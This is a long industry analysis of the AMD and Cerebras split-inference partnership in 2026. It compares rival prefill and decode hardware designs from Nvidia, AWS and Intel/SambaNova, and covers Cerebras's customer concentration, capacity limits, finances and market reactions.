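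Nvidia's deal gave it another product to sell, while AMD's gave it a customer for its racks. When Nebius buys an LPX rack, Nvidia earns money from the decode hardware as well as the GPUs. When someone pays for tokens from the joint AMD and Cerebras service, Cerebras keeps the revenue. AMD has already been paid for its racks and earns more only if Cerebras buys more of them. If Meta or Microsoft wants to add a fast tier to its own Helios racks, AMD has no wafer to offer unless Cerebras agrees to sell one.

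AMD is also easier to replace, because Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs can process prompts for Cerebras's wafers too. Cerebras could use another supplier in its next data center without changing its product much. Nvidia can't lose access to the LPU that way because it has already licensed the technology from Groq.

#### The case for buying

Buying makes most sense if fast decode becomes a large, permanent part of the market. The owner then earns the margin on every part of the system and can use tightly integrated designs, such as layer-by-layer splitting, that are difficult to build across two companies. Keeping the technology from competitors also has some value, though Nvidia is unlikely to give this as a reason during an antitrust investigation.

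Xie and colleagues think that events have already proved Nvidia right. Their firm had long disliked SRAM machines but changed its mind after the Groq deal. They argue that Huang must have seen at least $20 billion of value in the deal, and that the surge in demand for fast coding models a few months later confirmed his judgment. That surge shows that people want fast tokens, but it doesn't show that LPUs are the best way to produce them. Nvidia's willingness to pay $20 billion also isn't independent evidence that the deal was worth that much.

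#### The case for partnering

Partnering makes more sense if nobody yet knows how large the market is or which design will win. In October, OpenAI put a fast version of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary Blackwell GPUs, possibly at half the speed of its Cerebras service. If GPUs keep catching up, demand for separate decode hardware could shrink. AMD would then lose some rack sales, while Nvidia would have spent $20 billion on a product with fewer uses.

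AMD also avoids the legal trouble surrounding Nvidia's deal. The Justice Department is investigating how Nvidia arranged it, and former staff are suing Groq's board over it. Regulators have much less to object to in AMD's partnership with Cerebras, because both companies stay independent and free to work with others.

Partnering was probably the better choice in July for a company of AMD's size. It saved money, but its drawback became clearer on 1 December. Nvidia can now pair its GPUs with Cerebras' wafers as AMD does, and it also has the LPU. AMD still has no very fast decode machine of its own. Its best way to get one may be the inference startup it recently bought, which Feldman expects to take a long time to produce anything.

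## Which other suppliers offer split or very fast inference?

AWS and Cerebras announced a split inference service on 13 March 2026, four months before Cerebras announced the AMD deal. Amazon's Trainium processors handle prefill, and Cerebras' CS-3 systems handle decode. In its June results, Cerebras (2026) specified Trainium3, the current generation of the Amazon chip. The Trainium servers send the KV cache to the CS-3 systems over Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter.

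Cerebras supplies CS-3s to AWS, which puts them in its own data centers and sells the output through Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. In the AMD deal, by contrast, Cerebras buys the racks from AMD and hosts them itself. AWS says the CS-3s will run under the same security and isolation system as its other servers, which should make them easier to adopt for companies that already keep their data with AWS.

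The service is late. AWS and Cerebras first promised it within "the next couple of months", and Futurum's *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* reported that AWS expected it in the second half of 2026. By August, Cerebras expected to bring split inference to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after the announcement. Talpade listed AWS among the partners with early access to Cerebras' software in November, so the project was still active then.

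AWS and Cerebras published different versions of the March press release. In AWS's version, the split service is available "exclusively" through Bedrock, while the Cerebras (2026) version has "soon" in place of "exclusively". Any exclusivity can't have covered all of Cerebras's split inference, because Cerebras offered the AMD version through its own cloud.

### The same fivefold gain

On the day of the AWS announcement, Cerebras (2026) promised "5x more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint". The AMD estimate came four months later, and in August Cerebras said it expected the same gain with both partners.

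Cerebras uses the same number for hardware space, power and throughput, which is another sign that it may be a round number. The repetition also weakens AMD's sales pitch, since Cerebras doesn't claim a larger gain with Helios than with Trainium.

Cerebras was more candid about the limits of splitting in March than in July. In March, it recommended separate machines for "large, stable workloads". It wrote that most customers have a mix of workloads with different ratios of prefill to decode, and that running both stages on the wafer is still ideal for that mix. AWS and Cerebras plan to support both setups, and Cerebras expects most customers to want to switch between them. According to IEEE ComSoc, AWS will also keep selling cheaper inference on Trainium alone.

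### One kind of chip for both stages

Most AI services still run prefill and decode on the same kind of chip, whether or not they separate the two stages. This approach can be fast, as with OpenAI's Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

Amazon and Google both have processors of this type that compete well on cost. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. The comparison is based on the total cost of owning the hardware rather than on rental prices.

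Trainium3 is also fast. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion used per token, which makes it slightly larger than Kimi K2.6. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone, and that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half that speed.

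At 400 tokens per second, the coding agent from the earlier example would finish its task in about 14 minutes, including ten spent on tools. A specialized decode machine could then save at most four more minutes. Ergo offers this speed as standard rather than as a premium tier, so it is a more serious threat to the joint service than a slow GPU cloud would be.

### Two kinds of chip from one maker

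Nvidia sells this design as Rubin GPUs with the Groq 3 LPX, and Amazon followed on 1 December with Trainium3SR. In Amazon's system, Trainium3 handles prefill, and a new Amazon chip that uses SRAM as its memory handles decode. Dotson reports a peak of 2,200 tokens per second for Ergo on the combined system, five and a half times its speed on Trainium3 alone.

That is more than twice the 981 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras' wafers. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure is a peak it reported itself, while Artificial Analysis tested a service open to customers. The models also differ in ways that matter. According to Xie and colleagues, three out of four attention layers in Ergo attend only to a window of recent tokens. In a conversation much longer than the window, Ergo's cache takes up little more than a quarter of the space it would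 need if every layer attended to the whole conversation. Its experts also use a function that turns every negative number into zero, so software can skip some multiplications. Both features suit fast inference on a chip with little memory.

Ergo's weights would still take up 550 GB of SRAM at 4 bits per parameter, which would require 13 Cerebras wafers or 1,100 of Nvidia's LPUs. Dotson doesn't report how many of Amazon's new chips the model needs, and that number will largely determine what the speed costs. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026) reports that Amazon will announce a price for the fast mode later.

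The new chip makes AWS a competitor to Cerebras as well as a customer. AWS signed up for CS-3s because it had no very fast decode machine, and now it has one that it can build without paying Cerebras. It may still want Cerebras's wafers for customers who use other models, or because it can't make enough of its own chips at first. Amazon's preview is limited, with more capacity due over the following months.

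Amazon could also compete with AMD to supply Cerebras's own data centers. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 instead of only renting it out through AWS. Cerebras could then, in principle, buy Trainium3 and use it in place of Helios.

### Chips from two makers

AMD's partnership belongs in this group, as do the AWS agreement and the one Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December. Nvidia describes joint engineering on software and whole racks, starting with its GB300 racks and the CS-3. The two companies are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other makers' chips use Nvidia's fast internal links. AMD and Cerebras have announced nothing comparable, so if that works out, the wafer could end up more tightly connected to Nvidia's GPUs than to AMD's.

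Cerebras also lets data center operators choose their own prefill chips, so they can use a wafer for decode without buying from AMD. Besides AWS, Talpade names Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as companies with early access to the software.

The main alternative without Cerebras comes from Intel and SambaNova, a startup that makes a processor called the reconfigurable dataflow unit (RDU). In the design Intel (2026) announced on 8 April, GPUs do prefill, RDUs do decode, and Intel's Xeon 6 CPUs manage the system and carry out the agent's actions. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform* gives compiling and running code as examples of those actions and identifies the decode chip as SambaNova's SN50. Intel expected the system to be available in the second half of 2026.

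Unlike the wafer, the SN50 combines SRAM and HBM with 2 TB of DDR5, according to Wccftech's *Intel SambaNova collaboration is one answer to Nvidia's Groq partnership*. The DDR5 is slow, but it could store the caches of idle conversations while agents wait for their tools. It has room for more than 280 Kimi caches of 100,000 tokens each.

Intel describes the RDUs as providing "high throughput decode" and doesn't promise record speed for a single user. As Wccftech points out, SambaNova gave little detail about performance with particular GPUs, so there is no figure to compare with Cerebras' fivefold claim. Intel's most interesting idea is probably its focus on the CPU, because a fast coding agent spends most of its time waiting for tools. A faster CPU might shorten that wait, but Intel would have to show that its own CPUs do so.

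### What each design asks of the buyer

#### Software

An operator that uses one kind of chip has one set of programs to maintain, though these may differ from the familiar ones for Nvidia's GPUs. Chen and colleagues write that software for Trainium used to be a huge challenge but no longer is.

Two kinds of chip need two sets of programs and a way to pass the cache between them. If Amazon or Nvidia makes both chips, that one company is responsible for making this work. If two companies make them, both must support a new model and agree on the layout of its cache before it can be served, which could take a while for a model with an unusual form of attention. When answers are wrong, the operator also has to find out which company's half caused the error.

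Cerebras reduces this burden with a complete software package, and Intel and SambaNova plan an integrated one. Jon Peddie Research's *SambaNova and Intel target agentic inference* noted that they were still optimizing their software. Intel emphasizes that Xeon runs standard x86 programs. This helps with the tools an agent uses, but not with the transfer from GPU to RDU, which is the harder problem.

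#### Spare parts

An operator with 20 identical machines might keep two spares and use them for any two failures. If it instead has two kinds of machine, with ten machines and one spare of each kind, it will be one machine short when two of the same kind fail.

Wafers make this more expensive. Each wafer in a chain holds different layers of the model, so if one fails, the whole chain stops until a replacement has loaded the missing layers. Based on the earlier estimate of more than $20 million for about 40 wafers, each spare kept on standby would cost half a million dollars or more. A GPU operator can use a spare server for other work until it is needed as a replacement.

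#### Fixed ratios

The ratio of prefill to decode machines is the hardest thing to change after the purchase. Suppose an operator has 8 machines for prefill and 4 for decode, all fully busy. If its customers switch to a reasoning model and answers become twice as long, the same number of requests would need 8 decode machines. If the two groups use different hardware, the 4 decode machines can handle only half as many requests as before, and half of the prefill machines sit idle. If all 12 machines are identical, the operator can move 2 from prefill to decode and handle three-quarters as many requests.

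Specialized hardware has to be good enough to make up for such losses, which is probably why Cerebras advises using separate machines for stable workloads.

Customers who buy tokens through Cerebras Cloud or Bedrock don't have to deal with any of this directly. The cloud operator chooses the machines, keeps the spares, pays for idle time and recovers the cost through its prices. A large operator can also smooth out changes in demand by combining the traffic of many customers. Companies that want the hardware in their own buildings have a much harder decision, especially if they can afford only a few racks.

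### What could customers use in early December?

The table shows how far each supplier had got. The dates for products that had not arrived are the suppliers' own expectations.

| Design | Prefill | Decode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of chip | Trainium3 | Trainium3 | Ergo available on Bedrock |
| One kind of chip | Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast released in October |
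| Two kinds, one maker | Trainium3 | Trainium3SR's SRAM chip | Limited preview since 1 December |
| Two kinds, one maker | Nvidia Rubin | Groq 3 LPX, alone or with Rubin | In full production since August, with Nebius as first adopter |
| Two makers | AMD Instinct | Cerebras CS-3 | In production on Cerebras' cloud in November |
| Two makers | Nvidia GB300 | Cerebras CS-3 | Due on Cerebras Cloud in 2026, with installation at customers' sites under way |
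| Two makers | Trainium3 | Cerebras CS-3 | Early access, due on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Two makers | GPUs of the buyer's choice | SambaNova SN50 | Expected in the second half of 2026 |

AMD's pairing was the first that Cerebras reported in production, even though the AWS version had a four-month head start. This may be partly because Cerebras installed AMD's GPUs in a cloud it already ran, while the AWS version has to fit into another company's data centers, network and security system.

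AMD's lead over Nvidia is only weeks, and both pairings use the same Cerebras wafer and the same cloud, so AMD will have to compete for Cerebras' next order on price, power use and delivery dates. AMD could still sell many racks if Cerebras expands faster than any one supplier can deliver.

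## What did each company stand to gain, and how did the market respond?

The partnership lets AMD sell into the fastest part of the inference market without designing an SRAM chip, though Cerebras is a small customer by AMD's standards. Cerebras has more at stake, because it can't build data centers fast enough to meet demand and the joint service could produce more tokens per wafer.

### A minor Helios customer

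AMD's main Helios customers measure their orders in gigawatts. Anthropic's order is for up to 2 gigawatts, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027, according to Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026), a condensed transcript of AMD's August earnings call. AMD also has a 6-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, according to Rallies' *AMD Debuts Helios AI Platform, Secures 6GW OpenAI Partnership and HBM Growth*. That agreement covers several generations of hardware, so Helios will supply only part of it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Meta's first Helios racks were running by late October.

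| Customer | Announced scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts over several generations | First Helios racks expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
| Meta | "Gigawatt-scale" | First racks running by late October 2026 |
| Microsoft | "At scale" on its Azure cloud, with no figure | Not given |
| Cerebras | No figure | Joint service expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

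Cerebras' data center contracts put a rough upper limit on its Helios order. In August, Cerebras had about 600 megawatts running or due by the end of 2027. Under the earlier estimate of what a fivefold gain requires, Helios would use about 45% of the joint service's power. If Cerebras ran the joint service in every data center, Helios would get about 270 megawatts.

An analyst on AMD's August call suggested that each gigawatt brings AMD at least $15 billion, and AMD said this was roughly right. At that price, Cerebras's full capacity of 270 megawatts would be worth about $4 billion to AMD, compared with $30 billion for Anthropic's 2 gigawatts. Cerebras is unlikely to use all of its capacity for the joint service. If it used a tenth, it would need about 110 racks, worth roughly $400 million. AMD's data center GPUs brought in $2.8 billion in the second quarter, according to *AMD postQ* (Sharma,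 2026).

AMD probably made the deal more to compete with Nvidia than for the rack sales. Nvidia can sell a customer both GPUs and a very fast decode machine. Without a partner like Cerebras, AMD would have had nothing comparable to offer a customer who wanted that speed, and might have lost the GPU order too.

When an analyst asked on the August call how much fast inference would add to revenue, AMD gave no figure. It said that fast inference was "becoming increasingly relevant" and that the service should reach Cerebras Cloud in the fourth quarter.

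AMD has also put money into its larger customers. Wheatley reports that it committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and bought $1 billion of Meta shares. Neither AMD nor Cerebras has announced anything similar for their partnership.

### More tokens from the same wafers

Cerebras was so short of capacity in the second quarter that it leased back some of its own systems from customers. Bob Komin, the chief financial officer, said on the August call that this reduced gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, by about five percentage points. According to Zhitong Finance, gross margin was 40.6%, compared with a long-term target of at least 60%.

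Moving prompts to Helios could ease the shortage. Andrew Feldman told analysts that this would help Cerebras deliver more of its order backlog from a limited number of data centers.

It's less clear who would benefit when the customer is OpenAI. Its contract is for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, and Cerebras hasn't said whether Helios racks would count toward that total. If OpenAI pays by the megawatt, it could get the extra tokens for free, at least until the two companies renegotiate. Helios would also take up power that Cerebras could otherwise use for wafers. If OpenAI pays by the token, Cerebras would earn more from each data center. Feldman has refused to discuss this, so investors can't work out how much the joint service is worth on Cerebras' biggest contract.

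The benefit to Cerebras is clearer with other customers, because Cerebras Cloud can sell them the additional tokens directly, at a lower price if necessary, and keep all the revenue.

The deal also made Cerebras less dependent on AWS as a partner for split inference. Feldman told analysts that AMD and AWS together represented about half of the leading chip makers. A second partner gives Cerebras some bargaining power over the price of prefill hardware and an alternative if one partner is late, as AWS was.

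### How much does Cerebras depend on OpenAI?

OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras in January 2026. Cerebras would build and host the systems in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it was worth more than $10 billion, but in June Cerebras put the value at more than $20 billion. Both figures are minimums, so they don't strictly conflict.

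At more than $20 billion, the contract equals nearly four-fifths of Cerebras' $25.4 billion backlog at the end of June, which included nothing from AWS. The news site Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that Cerebras expected to recognize only 15% of its backlog as revenue in 2026 and 2027. That would be about $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion backlog it had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion in working capital in January. At the end of March, Cerebras still had $983 million in loans from customers on its balance sheet, $621 million of it due within a year. Cerebras looked seriously dependent on this money when it was a private company with limited cash. By the end of June, after going public, it had more than $8.6 billion in cash and investments, so it could easily have repaid the loan.

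Cerebras' data center construction costs matter more now. Komin said the company's largest customer, presumably OpenAI, will reimburse a significant part of them. If OpenAI cut back its plans, Cerebras could lose both future revenue and these reimbursements.

OpenAI also has a reason to buy more from Cerebras, which has given it warrants to buy Cerebras shares. Claw Times reports that OpenAI will receive all of the warrants only if it buys 2 gigawatts of computing power, about 2.7 times the amount in the contract. Claw Times is a weak source for such an important term, but such a condition would make sense because it works as a discount that grows with the customer's orders.

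Cerebras recorded $516 million of these customer warrants as an asset at the end of March, up from $152 million three months earlier. It will deduct this amount from revenue as customers buy its products. The accounts don't separate OpenAI's warrants from those of other customers, and Cerebras also announced its AWS partnership that quarter.

#### The share of revenue

Cerebras' sales don't yet reflect the full size of the OpenAI contract, but OpenAI's share is growing. Komin attributed most of the second quarter's growth to cloud services, and mentioned faster deployment for OpenAI as one reason. On the same call, Timothy Arcuri of the investment bank UBS asked whether OpenAI and AWS might account for two-thirds of revenue in 2027. Feldman didn't give a percentage, but said OpenAI would remain a big part of the business and its share would fall over time.

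Feldman also argued that critics had always found something to worry about. In 2021, they complained that Cerebras sold only to governments. Later they worried that it relied on a single government-backed cloud contract, and then that it had no large cloud companies as customers. Cerebras overcame each of these problems. But two of the three complaints were about relying on too narrow a group of customers, and the OpenAI contract has made that problem larger in dollar terms.

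TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026), a note on Cerebras's filing to go public, called customer concentration a significant risk that the company had yet to address. Cerebras names the same risk in its own legal notices, listing OpenAI, AWS, the Abu Dhabi technology company Group 42 and an Abu Dhabi university as the customers it depends on.

The AMD deal does little to directly reduce Cerebras' reliance on OpenAI, because AMD is a supplier. It would reduce that reliance only if cheaper tokens attracted enough other customers. AMD also depends partly on OpenAI, so a fall in OpenAI's spending would hurt both partners.

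#### The Microsoft deal

Cerebras announced Microsoft as a customer on 12 November. According to Wheatley, Feldman said the companies had signed the agreement a month earlier and revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027. Cerebras' backlog had risen only from $25 billion to $26 billion during the third quarter, and Wheatley thought this did little to settle concerns that its recent deals with Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were small.

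That argument doesn't apply to the Microsoft deal. The companies signed it after the third quarter ended on 30 September, so the $26 billion couldn't have included it. The next backlog figure will be much better evidence of the deal's size.

Microsoft is also deploying Helios on Azure, which makes it an obvious candidate to run AMD's racks and Cerebras' wafers together in its own data centers. This would help AMD more than the current arrangement, since Microsoft could buy far more racks than Cerebras could. But Microsoft hasn't announced any such plan, and it could also use its Cerebras capacity separately from Helios.

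### Back to the scarce parts

Cerebras has long presented its supply chain as an advantage. It told analysts in August that it doesn't need HBM, 3-nanometer production or CoWoS, a method the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC uses to mount processors and memory stacks on a shared base. All three were in short supply. TSMC makes Cerebras' wafers on an older 5-nanometer process, which costs less and has more capacity available.

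A Helios rack restores much of this dependence. Its 72 GPUs have 864 stacks of HBM, and mounting that memory beside the processors requires advanced packaging. An analyst on AMD's August call noted that Helios uses about 50% more HBM than competing systems. AMD also makes the rack's EPYC CPUs on a 2-nanometer process, which is newer than the 3-nanometer process Cerebras avoids.

If Helios used 45% of the power, each rack would serve about 12 CS-3s. Cerebras, which previously needed no GPUs or HBM, would need six GPUs and 72 stacks of HBM for every wafer.

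The extra hardware could still be worth the cost. At $15 billion per gigawatt, a Helios rack would cost about $3.7 million, or $300,000 for each wafer it serves. The earlier estimate for a wafer system was $500,000 or more. Adding Helios would therefore raise the hardware cost per wafer by up to 60%, so it would pay for itself if each wafer produced twice as many tokens. These figures exclude networking and power.

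Cerebras would also pay another chip maker's profit margin. Komin told analysts that Cerebras spends less per megawatt than most AI cloud companies because it mainly installs its own hardware, which it gets at cost. He also said that avoiding HBM protects Cerebras from rising memory prices. Neither advantage applies to Helios, since AMD's price for the rack includes its memory costs and its profit.

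In November, Lisa Su told analysts that AMD had secured wafers, packaging, memory and other key components, Wheatley reports. If production falls behind, AMD would still have to decide who gets racks first, and Cerebras would be competing with customers that order many times as much.

A delay would be manageable because Cerebras' wafers can process prompts themselves, but less efficiently. Feldman also said that older GPUs would improve throughput, though not as much as Helios. Switching to Trainium or Nvidia's GPUs would offer some protection against problems at AMD, but not against a general shortage of HBM, because those chips also use HBM.

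Another option would be a version of Helios with less memory. AMD told analysts in August that it can adjust the memory for workloads that benefit less from it, such as mid-sized models. Prefill for the joint service might be another such workload, since Kimi K2.6 fits on two of the rack's 72 GPUs and arithmetic limits how fast they can process long prompts. AMD hasn't said whether it has discussed this with Cerebras.

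In November, Feldman told analysts that long waits and high prices for GPUs created an opportunity for Cerebras to sell more hardware. He is probably right about customers who buy only wafers, but the same waits and prices are a problem for the joint service, which needs both wafers and GPUs.

### What the share prices can and can't show

Cerebras' shares rose nearly 5% on 23 July, to above $220, according to TechNews. They were still more than 18% below their high for the year, as Barchart's *CBRS Stock Alert* noted.

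The rise suggests that investors liked the news, but it doesn't show how much the deal is worth. Shares move for many reasons, including changes in the wider market, and a 5% move isn't unusual for a newly listed AI company. Investors also had no price, order size or sales forecast to work with. Some may have misunderstood the deal, as the headline writer at TechNews did.

AMD's share price that day is even less informative, because the effect of this modest partnership can't be separated from that of AMD's other news. The company launched Helios along with a new generation of server CPUs and several other products at the same event, and it had announced the Anthropic deal a day earlier.

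Cerebras' financial results moved its shares much more. They fell more than 18% before the market opened on 13 August, after the company missed key estimates (Reuters, *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative*, 2026). Feldman had promoted the AMD partnership at length on the previous day's call, but that evidently didn't reassure investors. The shares rose about 17% on 13 November, after Cerebras raised its annual sales forecast (Reuters, *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries*, 2026).

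AMD's shares also fell after its August results. Sharma attributes the drop to higher capital spending than investors expected. Sharma's summary of AMD's July event mentions the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but not the Cerebras partnership, which is consistent with the partnership's smaller scale.

### Analysts' questions

Wajeeh Khan argued in Barchart that the deal fixed "a major strategic vulnerability" by giving Cerebras a high-throughput machine for prompts, and that it reduced the company's reliance on a few large customers. The first point is reasonable, although Cerebras had already announced a similar arrangement with AWS. The second depends on whether new customers come. Khan called the launch in the second half of 2026 a critical test and described the deal as only one part of AMD's much larger AI strategy.

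Barchart also reported that analysts' average price target for Cerebras was $280, more than 25% above the share price. That average reflects their overall view of the company, including the OpenAI contract, so it doesn't show what they thought of the AMD deal specifically. Barchart produced the article with the help of automated tools, which is another reason for caution.

Cerebras faced tougher questions on its August call. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked when the AMD partnership would produce revenue. Feldman gave no date, and he mentioned buyers without naming them, which is little evidence of demand.

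Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether AMD's and Amazon's chips would work better in the split system than the Nvidia GPUs that operators already owned. Feldman said Cerebras hadn't tried that yet. So Cerebras seems to have chosen AMD without directly comparing it with Nvidia. Business reasons, such as price, availability and AMD's willingness to cooperate, may have mattered more.

Cerebras says it will increase throughput more than twentyfold by the end of 2027. Quinn Bolton of Needham asked whether this would remove some of the need for a second kind of chip, an awkward question for AMD. Feldman didn't rule it out. He said Cerebras was looking at several ways to raise throughput, including improvements to the split system.

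The CS-4 gives AMD little reason to worry so far. Its wafers run twice as fast but use almost twice as much power, so GPUs should keep most of their efficiency advantage in prefill. The twentyfold target may already include the fivefold gain from splitting the work. If so, Cerebras would need only another fourfold improvement from new hardware and software, but it would still need GPUs from AMD or another supplier to reach the target.

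## Had the joint service arrived by December 2026?

Yes, the joint service had arrived, though possibly without Helios. On 17 November, Talpade announced on Cerebras' behalf that split inference with AMD's Instinct GPUs was "now in production" on Cerebras' cloud. That met the July deadline and the tighter one Cerebras set in August. The July plan was to use Helios racks, but Cerebras hasn't said whether the AMD GPUs it is using are in one.

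### Promises and deliveries

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Joint service on Cerebras Cloud in the second half of 2026 | Running since November |
| 23 July | Helios racks in Cerebras' data centers | Not confirmed |
| 29 July | Those racks in place before the end of 2026 | Not confirmed, with under four weeks left |
| 12 August | AMD system in production in the fourth quarter | Done |
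| 17 November | Split inference across "hundreds of megawatts" by the end of 2027 | Just begun |
| 1 December | A version with Nvidia's GPUs on Cerebras Cloud in 2026 | Not yet reported |

The first two promises come from the joint release with AMD, and the third from Julie Choi's interview with SiliconANGLE (2026). In its August results, Cerebras narrowed the window from half a year to the fourth quarter. Management repeated that date on the same day's earnings call, according to *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026).

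Most of the details eWeek found missing in July are still missing. Talpade names one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and gives no price or customer for the AMD pairing. Cerebras was already selling access to that model, so its users presumably moved to the split service without signing up and may not have noticed. Nobody has announced the joint service for Kimi K2.6, the model in the original performance estimate.

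### What happened on 14 November

Talpade also reports the first measurement of the pair in operation. On 14 November, Cerebras turned on split inference for its shared GPT-OSS-120B endpoint, an online address to which many customers send requests. Throughput per megawatt rose to five times its previous level, with no loss of speed. This is better evidence than July's modeling because it comes from real machines and traffic.

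It still doesn't confirm the July estimate, which was for Kimi, a model about eight times as large. GPT-OSS-120B fits on two wafers at 4 bits per parameter and leaves about 14 GB free on each for users' caches. Kimi needs 16 wafers and leaves only about 9 GB on each. A shortage of cache memory was one of the most likely reasons Kimi would fall short of a fivefold gain, so the smaller model was probably an easier test.

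The published chart covers about four hours of a Saturday. Demand from programmers and offices may be quite different on a weekday, and longer answers would reduce the gain. Talpade doesn't give the prompt lengths, the number of GPUs or the speed in tokens per second, or say whether the megawatts include cooling.

Throughput on a live endpoint also depends on how many requests customers send. For throughput per megawatt to rise fivefold in an afternoon, either traffic must have jumped or Cerebras must have served similar traffic with far fewer machines. The second seems more likely and would be a real saving, but the fivefold figure could overstate it if the wafers had been partly idle beforehand. Talpade doesn't say how busy they were.

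### Were the GPUs in Helios racks?

The first Helios shipments were due in September, with production building up into 2027. The joint system that Cerebras had "stood up" by 12 August must therefore have run on older Instinct GPUs or on early test units of the new ones.

Cerebras could have had a Helios rack by mid-November, since Meta's first ones were running in late October. It wouldn't have needed many, because under the earlier estimate for a fivefold gain, one rack processes prompts for about 12 CS-3s, enough for six copies of GPT-OSS-120B.

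Still, the November system seems more likely to have used older GPUs. AMD and Cerebras had spent months promoting Helios by name, and a first working installation would have been worth announcing. Talpade mentions only "AMD Instinct GPUs", which could also describe products AMD had been selling for years. If the system did use older GPUs, Helios could do even better than fivefold on the same traffic, since Feldman expected older GPUs to help less.

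#### The queue for racks

Cerebras' plans for 2027 require many more racks than the few needed for a small launch. Suppose split inference ran across 300 megawatts and GPUs used 45% of that power, or 135 megawatts. That would be about 550 Helios racks at 245 kW each, if AMD supplied all the GPUs.

Anthropic's first gigawatt alone would take roughly 4,000 racks, starting in the first half of 2027. Cerebras would presumably want many of its own then, and OpenAI and Microsoft are also waiting for racks. AMD could fit 550 racks into a production run of many thousands, but a customer ordering so few has little power to insist on a delivery date.

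Lisa Su gave an assurance in November that AMD had secured its key components. This makes a long general delay less likely, but it doesn't show when Cerebras will receive its own racks.

Cerebras now has another supplier, Nvidia, whose GB300 racks are due on Cerebras Cloud before the end of the year. Nvidia promises more throughput per megawatt but doesn't say how much more. The GB300 was already on the market, so the Nvidia version doesn't depend on a new rack reaching full production. If Helios is late, Cerebras can buy from Nvidia instead, and AMD could lose orders it had expected to fill in 2027.

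### Cerebras is short of data center space

Bob Komin, Cerebras' chief financial officer, named capacity as the limit on cloud revenue in November. The company's quarterly figures fit that explanation. The third-quarter numbers below come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones from Cerebras' August results:

| Revenue in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
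|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | $82.8 million | $126.0 million | $141.9 million |
| Hardware | $110.6 million | $54.1 million | $68.9 million |
| Total | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |

Cerebras's cloud revenue in the third quarter was up 265% from a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 52% in the second quarter to 13% in the third. A drop in demand could cause the same slowdown, but a shortage of working machines is the better explanation because Cerebras had been leasing back its own systems from customers to keep up with demand.

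Over a year, Cerebras did shift from shrinking hardware sales toward cloud contracts, as 24/7 Wall St. describes. Over the latest quarter, though, hardware sales grew 27%, about twice as fast as cloud. That would also be expected if Cerebras could build systems faster than it could find places to run them, because customers who buy hardware supply the building and the power themselves.

News reports disagreed about whether the quarter beat expectations because they used different measures of revenue. Wheatley compared core revenue of $230.9 million, which leaves out some accounting adjustments, with analysts' forecast of $214.7 million and called it a comfortable beat. 24/7 Wall St. compared total revenue of $210.8 million with the same forecast and called it a narrow miss. Wheatley's comparison is the right one, because Cerebras had forecast $214 to $216 million in core revenue and analysts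 were evidently using that measure.

Cerebras forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $310 million to $330 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). That would be 34% to 43% above the third quarter's core revenue. Cerebras also raised its full-year core forecast from at most $890 million to between $940 million and $960 million. The joint service started halfway through the quarter, and Cerebras has disclosed only one model running on it, so it probably accounts for little of the increase. New data center space and hardware sales are more likely sources.

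#### The megawatts

By November, Talpade was writing of a "planned 700MW", compared with about 600 megawatts that Cerebras had running or under contract in August. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a company can plan for space it hasn't yet leased. Running capacity is what limits sales today, and Cerebras hasn't disclosed how much of either total is running.

OpenAI's contract alone is for 750 megawatts, more than everything in Cerebras' plan. The two totals are consistent because OpenAI's capacity arrives in stages through 2028. But Cerebras has also promised capacity to AWS, Microsoft and several coding companies, and 杨 reports that it signed six deals worth more than $30 million each in the second quarter. Cerebras also plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, to over $2.8 billion based on the current forecast for 2026.

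Factories seem to be less of a problem. Cerebras expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, with new production lines at three contract manufacturers, and it had secured wafers from TSMC.

#### The money

Cerebras also has to pay for data centers before they bring in revenue. It spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. It had $8.6 billion in cash and investments and could borrow up to $850 million under a credit line meant to speed up its data center expansion.

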